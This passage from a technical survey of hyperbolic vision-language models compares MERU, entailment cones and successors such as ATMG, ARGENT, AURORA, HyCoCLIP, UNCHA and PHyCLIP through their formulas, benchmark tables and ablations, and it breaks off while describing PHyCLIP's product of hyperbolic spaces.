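Besides the weights of the network, MERU learns four single numbers: two projection scales, a temperature and the curvature parameter c.

The projection scales prevent numerical overflow. With CLIP's usual initialisation, a 512-dimensional output vector has an expected length of √512, or about 22.6. At c = 1, the exponential map would turn this into a spatial norm of sinh 22.6, more than three billion. MERU therefore multiplies all image vectors by one learned scale and all text vectors by another before applying the map. Both scales start at 1/√512, which makes the initial expected length 1. After training, they can be merged into the preceding linear layers.

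The temperature τ starts at 0.07 and may not fall below 0.01. The curvature parameter c starts at 1, and the training code clamps it between 0.1 and 10. Desai and colleagues added this clamp to keep training stable. MERU learns all four numbers as logarithms, which keeps them positive.

The scalars are partly redundant. If all vectors become twice as long and c falls to a quarter of its value, every geodesic distance doubles, and doubling the temperature then leaves the contrastive loss unchanged. The contrastive loss alone therefore does not determine c, except where one of the limits prevents this rescaling. The effect of curvature depends jointly on c and distance from the origin, so the scaled radius, u = √c · ρ, is a convenient measure. In the example above, u is 1.18 at c = 1 and 0.32 at c = 0.1.

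Desai and colleagues tested two of these choices by changing one at a time. Fixing c at 1 changed the medium-sized model's ImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 37.5% to 37.9%, but reduced the largest model's from 38.8% to 0.7%. When they used the Lorentzian inner product itself as the similarity in the contrastive loss, the medium-sized model still trained successfully, but the largest did not converge. The inner product grows exponentially with distance from the origin, whereas the geodesic distance contains an arcosh, which behaves like a logarithm for large values and undoes this growth.

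Numerical problems also appeared in later work with MERU. In *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to forget concepts such as "dog" by pushing matching images and captions apart. They had to limit the size of the training updates, which otherwise grew uncontrollably. MERU's original training recipe has no such limit.

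### Training data and baseline

OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, so Desai and colleagues trained MERU on a public dataset, *RedCaps*, and trained their own CLIP models on the same data for comparison. *RedCaps* (Desai, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) contains 12 million images with captions from hand-picked Reddit forums. During training, the name of the forum sometimes preceded the caption.

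They trained both models with small, base and large image encoders (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L). Each run had 120,000 steps of 2,048 pairs, or about 20 passes through the data. The smallest CLIP model took about 14 hours to train on eight graphics processors.

The comparison models were reasonably strong. The small CLIP model averaged 38.1% accuracy on 16 classification datasets, compared with 32.6% for an earlier public version trained on Flickr photographs. Most of the improvement came from switching the training data from the Flickr photographs to RedCaps, which raised the average from 31.1% to 37.1%. The switch brought large gains on food and pets, which are popular subjects on Reddit, and a loss of nearly 14 points on scene recognition. The six-point average gain from changing the data is much larger than any difference in average accuracy between MERU and CLIP.

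### Benchmark results

The table shows zero-shot results for the three sizes, in percent. The retrieval scores measure how often a correct match appears among the top five results. Flickr30K, like COCO, is a set of photographs with five captions each.

| Test | ViT-S CLIP | ViT-S MERU | ViT-B CLIP | ViT-B MERU | ViT-L CLIP | ViT-L MERU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 34.3 | 34.4 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 38.8 |
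| Average of 16 classification datasets | 38.1 | 38.8 | 41.5 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| COCO, caption to image | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.9 | 33.2 | 31.7 | 32.6 |
| COCO, image to caption | 37.5 | 39.0 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 41.9 |
| Flickr30K, caption to image | 35.3 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 39.6 |
| Flickr30K, image to caption | 42.1 | 43.5 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 47.8 | 50.3 |

MERU has a small but fairly consistent lead in retrieval. It did better than CLIP in 22 of 24 comparisons, counting both the top five and the top ten results. Both exceptions were in finding captions on Flickr30K with the ViT-B encoder.

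The classification results are more mixed. Desai and colleagues count MERU as equal to or better than CLIP on 13 of the 16 datasets, but when each encoder size is counted separately, the figure is 10 for ViT-S, 11 for ViT-B and 12 for ViT-L. MERU's lead in the ViT-S average depends on one dataset, the satellite images of EuroSAT, on which it scored 30.4% and CLIP 18.6%. On four other datasets, including medical scans and film reviews rendered as images, both models performed at about the level of chance, so those results don't help compare them.

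MERU did worst on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, where its ViT-S model scored 52.0% and CLIP scored 60.1%. One reason may be that MERU mislabelled other pictures as dogs. When Pujol Vidal and colleagues tested the same two models with a different prompt, MERU recognised 94.6% of the dogs but only 38.1% of the pictures in the other nine categories, and it often labelled horses as dogs. CLIP recognised 66.4% of the dogs and 59.4% of the other pictures.

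Many of these differences are small enough to be chance. Desai and colleagues report one score for each model and don't estimate how much it would vary if they repeated the training. Kim and colleagues later trained two versions of the ViT-B model on another dataset, with three random seeds each. The gap between the versions varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.9 points, depending on the benchmark. MERU's 0.4-point deficit on ImageNet with ViT-B and its leads of 0.3 and 0.4 points on COCO are about that size. The retrieval results are consistent across encoder sizes, which is better evidence of a real gain than any single result.

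MERU's advantage over CLIP in classification was clearer with smaller embeddings. In the embedding-width test described earlier, which used the ViT-L encoders, MERU's ImageNet accuracy was the same at 128 dimensions as at 512, and it led CLIP by 2.1 points at both 96 and 64 dimensions. In COCO retrieval, its lead peaked at 96 dimensions, at 1.4 points for finding images and 2.6 for finding captions, then shrank to less than a point for both at 64.

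Desai and colleagues also trained MERU without the entailment loss and concluded that hyperbolic space is enough to improve on CLIP. Retrieval results on COCO support this. The ViT-B model without the entailment loss found the right caption 43.5% of the time, compared with 41.4% for CLIP and 41.8% for the full MERU. On ImageNet, however, its accuracy was 36.2%, below CLIP's 37.9%, and the ViT-L version's was 33.8%, below CLIP's 38.4%. The entailment loss evidently helped classification, even though it was meant to impose an order on texts and images.

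The 2023 experiments did not include a flat model that scores pairs by distance and lets embedding lengths vary. Chou and Alam trained such models a year later and found that these matched or exceeded CLIP and supported hierarchical relationships at least as well as the hyperbolic alternative.

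## Entailment cones: turning generality into a region

Hyperbolic distance is symmetric, like cosine similarity, so it cannot show by itself which of two concepts is more general. Nickel and Kiela adjusted the distance with a heuristic term for the difference in the vectors' lengths. Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, instead gave each concept a cone-shaped region that starts at its embedding and opens away from the origin. The concept's more specific instances should lie inside this cone.

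### Why nested cones give an order

Order embeddings also give each concept a region, made up of the points that their coordinate rule ranks below it. Ganea and colleagues objected that these regions overlap heavily. In n dimensions, at most n of them can each have an unbounded part that the others don't overlap.

They required four properties of a cone. It must be symmetric around an axis that points directly away from the origin. Its width must depend only on the concept's distance from the origin and must change continuously with that distance. The cones must also be nested, so if "labrador" lies in the cone of "dog", the whole cone of "labrador" must too. Nesting makes the relation transitive, because any photograph in the cone of "labrador" is also in the cone of "dog".

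Nesting also determines how wide the cones can be. Suppose that a concept in flat space lies at distance r from the origin and that its half-aperture, the angle between the cone's axis and its side, is ψ. Now place a more specific concept exactly on the side of this cone, at distance r′. Its own cone stays inside only if its half-aperture is no larger than the angle between its outward direction and the side it sits on. By the law of sines, the sine of that angle is r sin ψ / r′. The product r sin ψ therefore must not increase with distance from the origin. The widest permitted cones keep it equal to a constant K:

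$$\sin\psi = \frac{K}{r} \;\;\text{(flat)}, \qquad \sin\psi = \frac{2K}{\sinh r} \;\;\text{(hyperbolic, } c = 1\text{)}$$

The hyperbolic law of sines has sinh r in place of r, and the factor of 2 comes from the coordinates of the Poincaré ball. In the flat plane, if you extend the sides of any cone backwards, they touch a circle of radius K around the origin. A concept inside that circle has no cone, because the sine of the cone's half-angle would have to exceed 1. Hyperbolic space also has a region around the origin where concepts have no cone.

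Ganea and colleagues tested the cones on WordNet nouns. The training data always included the direct links between nouns, plus a varying share of the relations these links imply by transitivity. The test was to distinguish other implied relations from false ones. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, in percent.

| Method | 5 dimensions, 10% of implied relations | 5 dimensions, 50% | 10 dimensions, 10% | 10 dimensions, 50% |
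|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order embeddings | 70.2 | 81.7 | 69.7 | 84.1 |
| Flat cones | 69.7 | 77.4 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| Hyperbolic cones | 80.1 | 92.8 | 85.9 | 94.4 |

The comparison favours hyperbolic cones, but the two kinds of cone started training from different embeddings. When Ganea and colleagues also started the flat cones from Poincaré embeddings, the flat cones performed on par with the hyperbolic ones. Much of the difference therefore came from the initial layout of the points. With no implied relations in training, hyperbolic cones scored only 29.2% and 32.2%, below order embeddings at 34.4% and 43.0%. Nesting guarantees the implied relations only if the model places the direct links correctly, and it doesn't prevent false pairs.

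### The entailment loss in MERU

Le, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings*, carried the cones over to the Lorentz model with c fixed at 1, and Desai and colleagues extended them to a learned c. For a text x with spatial norm ρ, the half-aperture ω, beside its flat counterpart, is

$$\omega_{\text{curved}}(x) = \arcsin\frac{2K}{\sqrt{c}\,\rho}, \qquad \omega_{\text{flat}}(x) = \arcsin\frac{K}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

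MERU uses K = 0.1. To decide whether an image y lies in the cone, the loss needs the exterior angle φ, the angle at x between the outward direction from the origin and the direction to y:

$$\varphi_{\text{curved}}(x,y) = \arccos\frac{y_{\text{time}} + x_{\text{time}}\,c\,\langle x,y\rangle_{\mathcal{L}}}{\rho\,\sqrt{(c\,\langle x,y\rangle_{\mathcal{L}})^2 - 1}}$$

$$\varphi_{\text{flat}}(x,y) = \arccos\frac{x\cdot(y-x)}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y-x\rVert}$$

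An exterior angle of zero means that the image lies directly behind the text as seen from the origin. The flat formula works for any vectors, including CLIP's, once someone has chosen a point to serve as the root. The entailment loss is a hinge, which stays at zero until the image leaves the cone and then grows with the excess angle:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entail}}(x,y) = \max\bigl(0,\; \varphi(x,y) - \omega(x)\bigr)$$

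The relation is asymmetric. An image inside the text's cone is further from the origin than the text, so the text cannot lie inside the image's cone.

MERU lacks several safeguards of the original method. Ganea and colleagues also trained on false pairs, applying a penalty unless the specific concept lay outside the cone by a small margin. They kept the curvature fixed and moved any embedding that entered the gap around the origin back out. MERU applies the entailment loss only to matching pairs and learns the curvature. If a text embedding enters the gap, MERU's code sets the half-aperture of its cone to 90°.

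### How wide the cones are

The half-apertures below use K = 0.1.

| Spatial norm ρ (or flat length) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, c = 1 | 90° | 23.6° | 11.5° | 5.7° | 2.3° |
| Hyperbolic, c = 0.1 | 90° | 90° | 39.2° | 18.4° | 7.3° |
| Flat | 30° | 11.5° | 5.7° | 2.9° | 1.1° |

The hyperbolic half-aperture depends on ρ in the same way as the flat one, but with a larger constant, 0.2 at c = 1 and 0.63 at c = 0.1. Seen from the origin, though, a hyperbolic cone stays narrower as it extends outward. A flat cone with a half-aperture of 11.5° eventually spreads 11.5° to each side of its axis, while a hyperbolic cone with the same half-aperture, at c = 1 and ρ = 1, never spreads more than 4.8°. In the plane, 37 of these hyperbolic cones fit around the origin without overlapping, compared with 15 flat ones. At c = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the advantage shrinks to six cones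 against four.

Narrow cones suit trees, but a photograph may belong below several texts. If "a cat" and "a dog" both have ρ = 1 at c = 1 and their directions differ by more than 9.6° in the plane, their cones never meet, so a photograph of both animals must lie outside at least one of them. Wider cones can both contain the photograph, so training on captions that mention different parts of a scene can favor wider cones.

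### Satisfying the loss without learning an order

The half-aperture depends only on the scaled radius, u = √c · ρ, and reaches 90° when u falls to 0.2. Below that value the cone is saturated, so its width no longer distinguishes concepts. Saturation begins at ρ = 0.2 if c = 1, and at ρ = 0.63 if c = 0.1. *ARGENT* reports that many embeddings in earlier hyperbolic models have radii below 0.63, and Kim and colleagues found saturated or nearly saturated cones in the trained models they audited.

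A model can reach saturation by shrinking either the norms or the curvature. Take a text with space coordinates (1, 0) and its image at (2, 0.5). At c = 1 the exterior angle is 43° and the half-aperture is 11.5°, so the image lies about 31° outside the cone. If c falls to 0.1 and the space coordinates stay the same, the exterior angle drops to 29° and the half-aperture rises to 39.2°, which brings the loss to zero. Keeping c at 1 and moving the text to (0.2, 0) also brings the loss to zero, because its half-aperture is then 90°. Neither change requires the model to place "dog" above "labrador". A single change in c also widens the cones of all texts at once.

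A saturated cone still requires the image to lie beyond a plane that passes through the text at right angles to the cone's axis. This is somewhat stricter than the condition *ARGENT* describes, which is that the image lie further from the origin than the text. In nearly flat space, an image 1.5 times as far out as its text must be within 48° of the text's direction, while an image ten times as far out can be up to 84° away. Moving all texts towards the origin therefore makes the condition easier to meet. This separates texts from images, which could look like a hierarchy, but it doesn't order the texts among themselves.

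Saturation also breaks transitivity. Transitivity requires that sin ψ times the scaled radius not increase with distance, but under saturation it does. For example, "animal" could be at (1, 0), "dog" at (1.1, 1) and "labrador" at (0, 3) in flat space, in units small enough for all three cones to saturate. "Dog" would then lie in the cone of "animal" and "labrador" in the cone of "dog", but "labrador" would lie outside the cone of "animal".

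### The conflict with the contrastive loss

The entailment loss needs a text and its image at different distances from the origin, whereas the contrastive loss draws them together. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision–Language Models*, show the conflict by rewriting the distance formula. For points at distances r and s from the origin, in directions θ apart, at c = 1:

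$$\cosh d = \cosh(s - r) + \sinh r\,\sinh s\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

The first term depends only on the difference in radius, and the second on the difference in direction, weighted by both radii. If the directions are the same, the distance is still s − r, and training can reduce it only by shrinking the radial gap that encodes specificity.

The conflict is sharpest when captions differ in generality. Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from the origin and the correct but general caption "a dog" lies at distance 0.5 in the same direction. A wrong caption at distance 1 is equally close to the image if its direction is 25° off. Moving "a dog" outwards, towards the radius of the image, can therefore reduce the contrastive loss. The conflict would be milder if all texts had one radius and all images another, because the difference in radius from the query would be the same for every candidate. The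 two losses are therefore more compatible with an order between texts and images than with an order within either group.

Ramasinghe, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Accept the Modality Gap*, make a different argument, about the images that belong to one text. Suppose the contrastive loss holds several photographs of cats at the same distance from "a cat". They prove for the hyperbolic plane that if the photographs are as far from one another as possible, at least one must lie outside the text's cone. This does not show that a trained model must violate its cones, since the contrastive loss does not require the photographs to be as far apart as possible. They also prove that if all the photographs stay in the cone, the area available to them shrinks exponentially as the contrastive loss pulls them towards the text. The exponential rate matters only at large distances, because close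 to the text the area falls with the square of the distance, as in flat space.

### Matching by exterior angle

Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore stopped using distance in the contrastive loss. Their model, ATMG, scores a text and an image by the exterior angle, so an image can lie anywhere along the ray behind its text. For text i, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(-\varphi(x_i,y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-\varphi(x_i,y_j)/\tau)}$$

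This loss includes mismatched pairs and has no aperture, so widening the cones cannot satisfy it. The full objective adds a second term of the same form that maximises π − φ for matching pairs. If both terms use the same temperature, the second duplicates the first, because adding π to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A regulariser also keeps the average text closer to the origin than the average image. This directly orders the two groups without affecting the order of individual concepts.

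They trained ATMG, MERU and CLIP with small image encoders on about 8 million RedCaps pairs. ATMG reached 29.7% on ImageNet, compared with 28.6% for MERU and 28.5% for CLIP. On COCO, ATMG ranked a correct caption in the top five for 32.6% of images, compared with 26.5% for MERU. It led MERU by only 0.3 points when finding images from captions.

They also fixed c at several values. MERU's ImageNet accuracy was 28.4% at c = 0.1 and 20.9% at c = 0.2, and training did not converge at 0.5 or above. ATMG stayed between 28.5% and 29.7% for every c from 0.1 to 3. Ramasinghe and colleagues conclude that the existing hyperbolic version of CLIP works well only in nearly flat space. However, Desai and colleagues trained their medium-sized MERU successfully at c = 1, though their largest model failed there. ATMG's steady accuracy shows that it can handle high curvature, but doesn't show that high curvature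 helps it. The encoders could cancel much of a change in c by rescaling their outputs, which would leave the exterior angles the same.

The evidence that ATMG learns a better hierarchy depends on whether parts or wholes should lie further from the origin. One test used images of cars and their parts, in chains such as car, hood, headlights, and counted a chain as correct if the parts lay further out than the whole. At c = 0.1, ATMG ordered 94.0% of the two-level chains correctly and MERU 19.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so MERU tended to place parts closer to the origin than wholes. Later models treat that order as correct, on the grounds that a crop contains less detail than the full picture. The text test is less ambiguous. Its correct order put adjectives closest to the origin, then nouns, then full captions, and ATMG ordered 73.5% of these three-level chains correctly and MERU 58.1%.

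### Removing the aperture

*ARGENT* keeps the distance-based contrastive loss and changes the entailment loss. Its diagnosis is that a model can shrink the norms of general concepts until their cones become half-spaces. HyCoCLIP, a successor to MERU that also learns from image regions and phrases, multiplies the half-aperture by an adjustable factor, which *ARGENT* considers an ad hoc repair. The new loss has no aperture and penalises the exterior angle itself:

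$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AdaEnt}} = \text{Huber}\bigl(h(x,y)\,\varphi(x,y)\bigr)$$

The Huber function is quadratic for small values and linear for large ones. For a text and an image, the weight h is 1. For two images or two texts, such as a crop and the full picture, h is 1 − e⁻ᵈ, where d is their distance. This weight is close to zero for near-duplicates, so the loss does not force a crop away from an almost identical picture. Pulling the general concept to the origin no longer removes the penalty, because the exterior angle falls only as far as the angle between the two concepts' directions from the origin.

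On its own, this loss pushes embeddings outwards. A regulariser, ‖x‖² − log‖x‖ applied to the space coordinates, penalises norms that are too large or too small. Its minimum is at a norm of 0.71 for both general and specific embeddings, so it works against radial order if its weight is too high. If c falls to 0.1, as it did in MERU, a norm of 0.71 corresponds to a scaled radius of only 0.22, where space is almost flat. Kim and colleagues could not audit the model because its code and weights were unavailable, and they consider it an open question whether such a loss makes real use of curvature.

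The ARGENT model beat HyCoCLIP on ImageNet by 1.5, 0.9 and 1.7 points with small, base and large encoders. It was also 1.1 to 1.2 points better at finding COCO images from captions. Its average accuracy on 16 classification datasets was 0.8 points lower than HyCoCLIP's with the small encoder, but 0.2 and 0.7 points higher with the base and large ones. Much of the improvement came from the regulariser. In a smaller experiment, removing it from the small model lowered classification accuracy from 22.8% to 20.8% and retrieval from 55.5% to 52.6%.

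*ARGENT* also introduces a test of hierarchy using HierarCaps, a dataset in which each image has four captions, from general to specific. The test converts the exterior angle between a caption and an image into a probability of entailment and measures how well this probability separates true pairs from false ones, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. ARGENT scored 99.3% to 99.5%, HyCoCLIP 96.8% to 98.0%, and MERU 55.5% to 60.4%. The true pairs include all four of an image's captions, while the false pairs use detailed captions of other images. A model can therefore get a perfect score by matching images to their own captions, even if it places the four captions in the wrong order. ARGENT also has an advantage over models trained with cones because its loss minimises the angle used in the test.

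### Direction for meaning, radius for specificity

Luo and colleagues' model, AURORA, separates the two tasks completely. It matches images and texts by the cosine of the angle between their directions from the origin, so radius does not affect the match. This is the same cosine similarity that CLIP uses, because the exponential map preserves directions. AURORA's contrastive loss classifies each pair separately as matching or not, whereas CLIP's picks one caption from the batch.

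A new kind of cone handles the order. Let r and s be the distances of a general and a specific concept from the origin, multiplied by √c, and let θ be the angle between their directions in radians. The specific concept lies in the cone if

$$s - r \ge \frac{\theta}{\beta}$$

with β = 8. A difference in radius of 0.1 allows an angle of 46°, and a difference of 0.39 allows any direction. The rule is transitive because differences in radius add up along a chain, while the angle between the two ends is never more than the sum of the angles on the way. The width depends on how far apart the two concepts are in radius, so moving both inwards by the same amount leaves the relation unchanged.

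This cone also works well for items with several parents. If "a cat" and "a dog" lie at the same radius in perpendicular directions, a photograph of both can belong to both cones if it lies just 0.1 further out. But because the cones include so much, a model could satisfy the rule for every true pair by placing all images 0.39 further out than all texts. AURORA therefore also trains on mismatched pairs and penalises those that satisfy the rule. It uses the same norm regulariser as ARGENT.

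Luo and colleagues trained AURORA on GRIT, a dataset that links phrases in captions to regions of images. With the small encoder, AURORA reached 41.5% on ImageNet, compared with 37.6% for ARGENT, 36.4% for HyCoCLIP and 32.7% for CLIP, and it scored best on 13 of 16 classification datasets. The table shows the effect of changing individual parts. Retrieval is the share of COCO captions for which the right image was among the top five, and the last column is the average number of steps in WordNet between the predicted and the true ImageNet category.

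| Matching by | Cone | Norm regulariser | ImageNet (%) | Retrieval (%) | WordNet error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Conventional | Yes | 37.3 | 52.7 | 3.85 |
| Direction | Conventional | Yes | 38.1 | 53.5 | 3.79 |
| Direction | None | No | 38.9 | 54.6 | 3.85 |
| Direction | None | Yes | 40.3 | 55.3 | 3.74 |
| Direction | AURORA's | Yes | 41.5 | 55.8 | 3.62 |

Removing the conventional cone raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.2 points, and adding the new one raised it by another 1.3. On every measure in the table, the model did worse with the conventional cone than with no cone. The version with neither a cone nor a regulariser uses only the directions of the encoders' output vectors, so it does not depend on hyperbolic geometry, yet its ImageNet accuracy exceeds ARGENT's. Most of AURORA's lead over earlier hyperbolic models therefore cannot come from curvature.

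Even the new cone hardly needs hyperbolic space. The scaled distance of an embedding from the origin is √c times the length of the encoder's flat output vector, so the rule depends only on the lengths and directions of these flat vectors, with c setting the scale. The same order would hold in flat space. Curvature enters the training objective only through the regulariser, which acts on the spatial norm after the exponential map. The experiments don't include a flat version of the cone, so they don't show whether the curvature in the regulariser makes a difference.

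The new cone does affect radius. Without it, the norms of full images largely overlapped with those of their crops, as did the norms of captions and phrases. With it, the distributions were more distinct, especially for text. Luo and colleagues also plotted ten paths from a broad category to a specific one, including paths ending in "leopard" and "zebra". With the cone, the texts moved outwards at each step on all ten paths. Without it, several paths reversed, although a few, including those for "laptop" and "desk", were already in order. Ten examples are too few to show how often the order holds, but they suggest that training on phrases and captions can carry over to taxonomic relations.

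## Image regions, product spaces and other geometries

MERU learns from whole images and whole captions, so its entailment loss never compares two texts or two images. Later hyperbolic models add cropped regions and short phrases to make those comparisons possible. Others split the embedding into many small hyperbolic spaces or use a non-hyperbolic geometry. Most of these models also add new data or new loss terms, so a higher score does not by itself show that the geometry helped.

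### Regions and phrases in HyCoCLIP

Pal, van Spengler and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Entailment Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, built HyCoCLIP by adding box supervision to MERU. Besides whole images and captions, the model trains on image regions paired with the phrases that describe them. To extract these pairs automatically, software picks out the nouns in a caption and drops abstract ones such as "humor" and "love". GLIP, an existing model that locates phrases in images, then predicts a box for each remaining noun. The software discards boxes that are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels or for which CLIP's confidence in the match is below 0.65. It also adds the longer phrases that contain the nouns, and drops any image left without a box.

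The main training set, GRIT, comes from a similar procedure and has 20.5 million image-caption pairs with 35.9 million boxes. On RedCaps, the procedure kept only 5.8 million of 11.4 million pairs, and the boxes tended to cover more of the picture. Because GLIP and CLIP select the boxes, box supervision passes on some of what those models learned from their own training data.

For a photograph I with caption T, and a crop with its phrase, HyCoCLIP's entailment loss trains four relations:

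$$T \succeq I, \qquad T_{\text{box}} \succeq I_{\text{box}}, \qquad I_{\text{box}} \succeq I, \qquad T_{\text{box}} \succeq T$$

For example, a photograph might show mineral water with fresh herbs on a garden table. The caption is above the photograph in the hierarchy, and the phrase "fresh herbs" is above both the caption and the crop that shows the herbs. The crop is above the photograph because herbs appear in many scenes and the photograph shows only one. All four relations concern the amount of detail, and none places "plant" above "herb", so a taxonomy can only emerge indirectly.

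HyCoCLIP multiplies the half-aperture by 0.7 when a text is above an image, and by 1.2 when both items are texts or both are images. The factor of 1.2 widens the half-aperture of a saturated cone from 90° to 108°, so a photograph can satisfy the loss even when it lies slightly nearer the origin than its own crop.

The contrastive loss still matches photographs with captions, but it also matches each crop with the whole caption and each phrase with the whole photograph. It does not contrast crops with phrases from other images, because two photographs in a batch may both show a table.

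The table gives results for the small encoder trained on GRIT. As in the AURORA table, retrieval scores count correct matches in the top five, and WordNet error is measured in steps.

| Model | Use of boxes | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | COCO, caption to image | COCO, image to caption | WordNet error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 36.7 | 70.2 | 53.7 | 69.3 | 4.02 |
| CLIP | Extra pairs | 36.2 | 84.2 | 47.1 | 60.7 | 4.03 |
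| MERU | None | 35.4 | 71.2 | 53.6 | 68.8 | 4.08 |
| MERU | Extra pairs | 35.0 | 85.0 | 46.6 | 72.7 | 4.08 |
| HyCoCLIP | Four relations | 41.7 | 85.0 | 55.2 | 69.5 | 3.55 |

CLIP and MERU both got slightly worse on ImageNet when trained with the boxes as extra image-text pairs, so more pairs alone do not explain HyCoCLIP's lead there. On CIFAR-10, however, the extra pairs brought MERU level with HyCoCLIP and CLIP to within a point of it.

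The WordNet error counts a correct answer as zero, so it falls whenever accuracy rises. Dividing it by the share of wrong answers gives about 6.4 steps per mistake for CLIP and 6.1 for HyCoCLIP. About two-thirds of HyCoCLIP's improvement on this measure therefore comes from making fewer mistakes, and the rest from making milder ones.

Extra pairs are also an incomplete control, because HyCoCLIP uses the boxes differently. Pal and colleagues removed one loss term at a time in shorter training runs on a smaller dataset. Without the term that matches crops with whole captions, ImageNet accuracy fell from 16.7% to 13.8%. Removing the caption-photograph entailment relation lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, and removing any one of the other three relations lowered it by 0.4 to 0.6 points. The most influential of these terms is therefore contrastive, and a flat model could use it too.

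HyCoCLIP did not include a CLIP baseline trained with its contrastive terms. The direction-only version of AURORA, which has no cone or norm regulariser, comes close to that control because it was also trained on GRIT's regions. It beat HyCoCLIP on ImageNet by 2.5 points. Box supervision with a suitable contrastive loss could therefore produce a gain as large as HyCoCLIP's without curvature.

### How well a part represents the whole

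HyCoCLIP treats all crops alike, although a crop showing a dog and most of a car says more about the scene than a crop of one wheel. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-guided Compositional Alignment*, introduced UNCHA to make this distinction. UNCHA gives each part an uncertainty, which should be low if the part represents the scene well:

$$u(x) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\lVert x \rVert}\right)$$

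Here ‖x‖ is the spatial norm. The uncertainty falls from 0.69 at the origin to 0.31 at a norm of 1 and approaches zero further out, so it is the radius on another scale. A representative crop should lie far from the origin, near the full picture, and an uninformative crop should lie close to the origin.

Uncertainty enters the training in two places. In the contrastive loss, UNCHA multiplies the temperature for each part by exp(u/2), which makes the loss less sensitive to uncertain parts. The multiplier can only range from 1 to 1.41. The second place is a calibration term,

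$$L\,e^{-u} + u + H$$

where L is the entailment loss between the part and the whole, treated as a fixed number. The first two terms are smallest at u = log L. Since u lies between 0 and 0.69, this target is within reach only if L is between 1 and 2. For smaller values of L, the two terms push the part outwards, but they push a badly fitting part less than a well-fitting one. H is the entropy of the uncertainties after a softmax, and minimising it encourages them to differ.

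On a sample of ImageNet pictures, a crop's uncertainty correlated at −0.74 with its similarity to the full picture. UNCHA also separated the radii of crops and full pictures more clearly than HyCoCLIP, which gives them similar norms.

With the base encoder, UNCHA reached 48.8% on ImageNet, compared with 45.8% for HyCoCLIP and 40.6% for CLIP. It found the right COCO image for 60.0% of captions, compared with 58.4% for HyCoCLIP and 57.4% for CLIP. CLIP and MERU had no region data in this comparison. The UNCHA paper also reports that the small CLIP model scored 35.8% on a scene dataset and 57.6% on an object dataset, but Pal and colleagues had reported 49.5% and 73.6% for what should be the same model. HyCoCLIP is the more informative baseline because it trained on the same boxes as UNCHA.

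The ablation below uses the small encoder. The HyCoCLIP row averages the individual scores that Kim, Jang and colleagues report for it.

| Model | General classification (%) | Fine-grained classification (%) | Finding captions (%) | Finding images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCHA | 69.0 | 25.5 | 83.8 | 73.9 |
| Without the calibration term | 64.6 | 23.0 | 79.6 | 69.7 |
| Without uncertainty in the contrastive loss | 65.1 | 23.9 | 80.8 | 70.6 |
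| Without the entropy term | 65.6 | 23.1 | 80.6 | 70.0 |
| HyCoCLIP | 66.8 | 25.0 | 83.0 | 72.9 |

Removing any one component leaves UNCHA worse than HyCoCLIP in all four columns, which is odd if each component separately improves on HyCoCLIP. The components may work only in combination, or the ablated models may have needed different settings. Another experiment also suggests that training is sensitive to small changes. Replacing the norm in the formula for u with the true hyperbolic distance from the origin lowered the caption-finding score from 83.8% to 79.4%, although the two differ by less than 2% for a norm of 1 at UNCHA's final curvature, c = 0.1.

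UNCHA's lead over HyCoCLIP may come from how it uses the boxes, since box supervision itself cannot explain it. UNCHA also trains each crop directly against its own phrase, which HyCoCLIP does not, and the ablation does not remove this term. This training resembles one of the tests, naming the object in a COCO crop, where UNCHA's base model scored 54.1%, HyCoCLIP 47.9% and CLIP 35.2%. On ComCo, which tests whether a classifier can recognise every object in a multi-object scene, HyCoCLIP did worse than CLIP. With two objects, HyCoCLIP scored 72.9%, CLIP 77.6% and UNCHA 77.9%.

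### Why one tree is not enough

Regions and phrases add relations that do not fit a tree. "A dog in a car" belongs below both "a dog" and "a car", which are in separate branches. *PHyCLIP* (Yoshikawa and Matsubara, 2026) distinguishes this kind of composition from taxonomy and proves that a single hyperbolic space cannot represent composition exactly.

The proof needs only four descriptions: an empty one, "dog", "car", and "dog and car". Let the distance between two descriptions be the number of objects that only one of them mentions. The empty description is then 2 away from "dog and car", and "dog" and "car" are both halfway between those two. In hyperbolic space, two points have only one shortest path between them, and so only one midpoint, which means "dog" and "car" would have to be the same point. The same argument applies to flat space with ordinary distances, where two points also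 have only one midpoint.

A second proof covers approximate embeddings. Suppose a description combines a position in an animal tree with a position in a vehicle tree, and its distance from another description is the sum of the distances in the two trees. Triangles in hyperbolic space are thin: every point on one side lies within a fixed distance of at least one of the other two sides. In the combined trees, a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (m, 0) and (0, m) can have a side whose midpoint is m/2 from both other sides. So as the trees get deeper, no hyperbolic space can hold these combinations with bounded distortion. For the shallow trees of everyday concepts, the distortion may be tolerable.

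### Adding distances across 64 spaces

PHyCLIP cuts the encoder's 512 output numbers into 64 segments of eight. The exponential map sends each segment to its own eight-dimensional hyperbolic space, called a factor, which has its own learned curvature. The distance between two embeddings is the average of the 64 separate distances:

$$d(X,Y) = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} d_i\left(x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\right)$$

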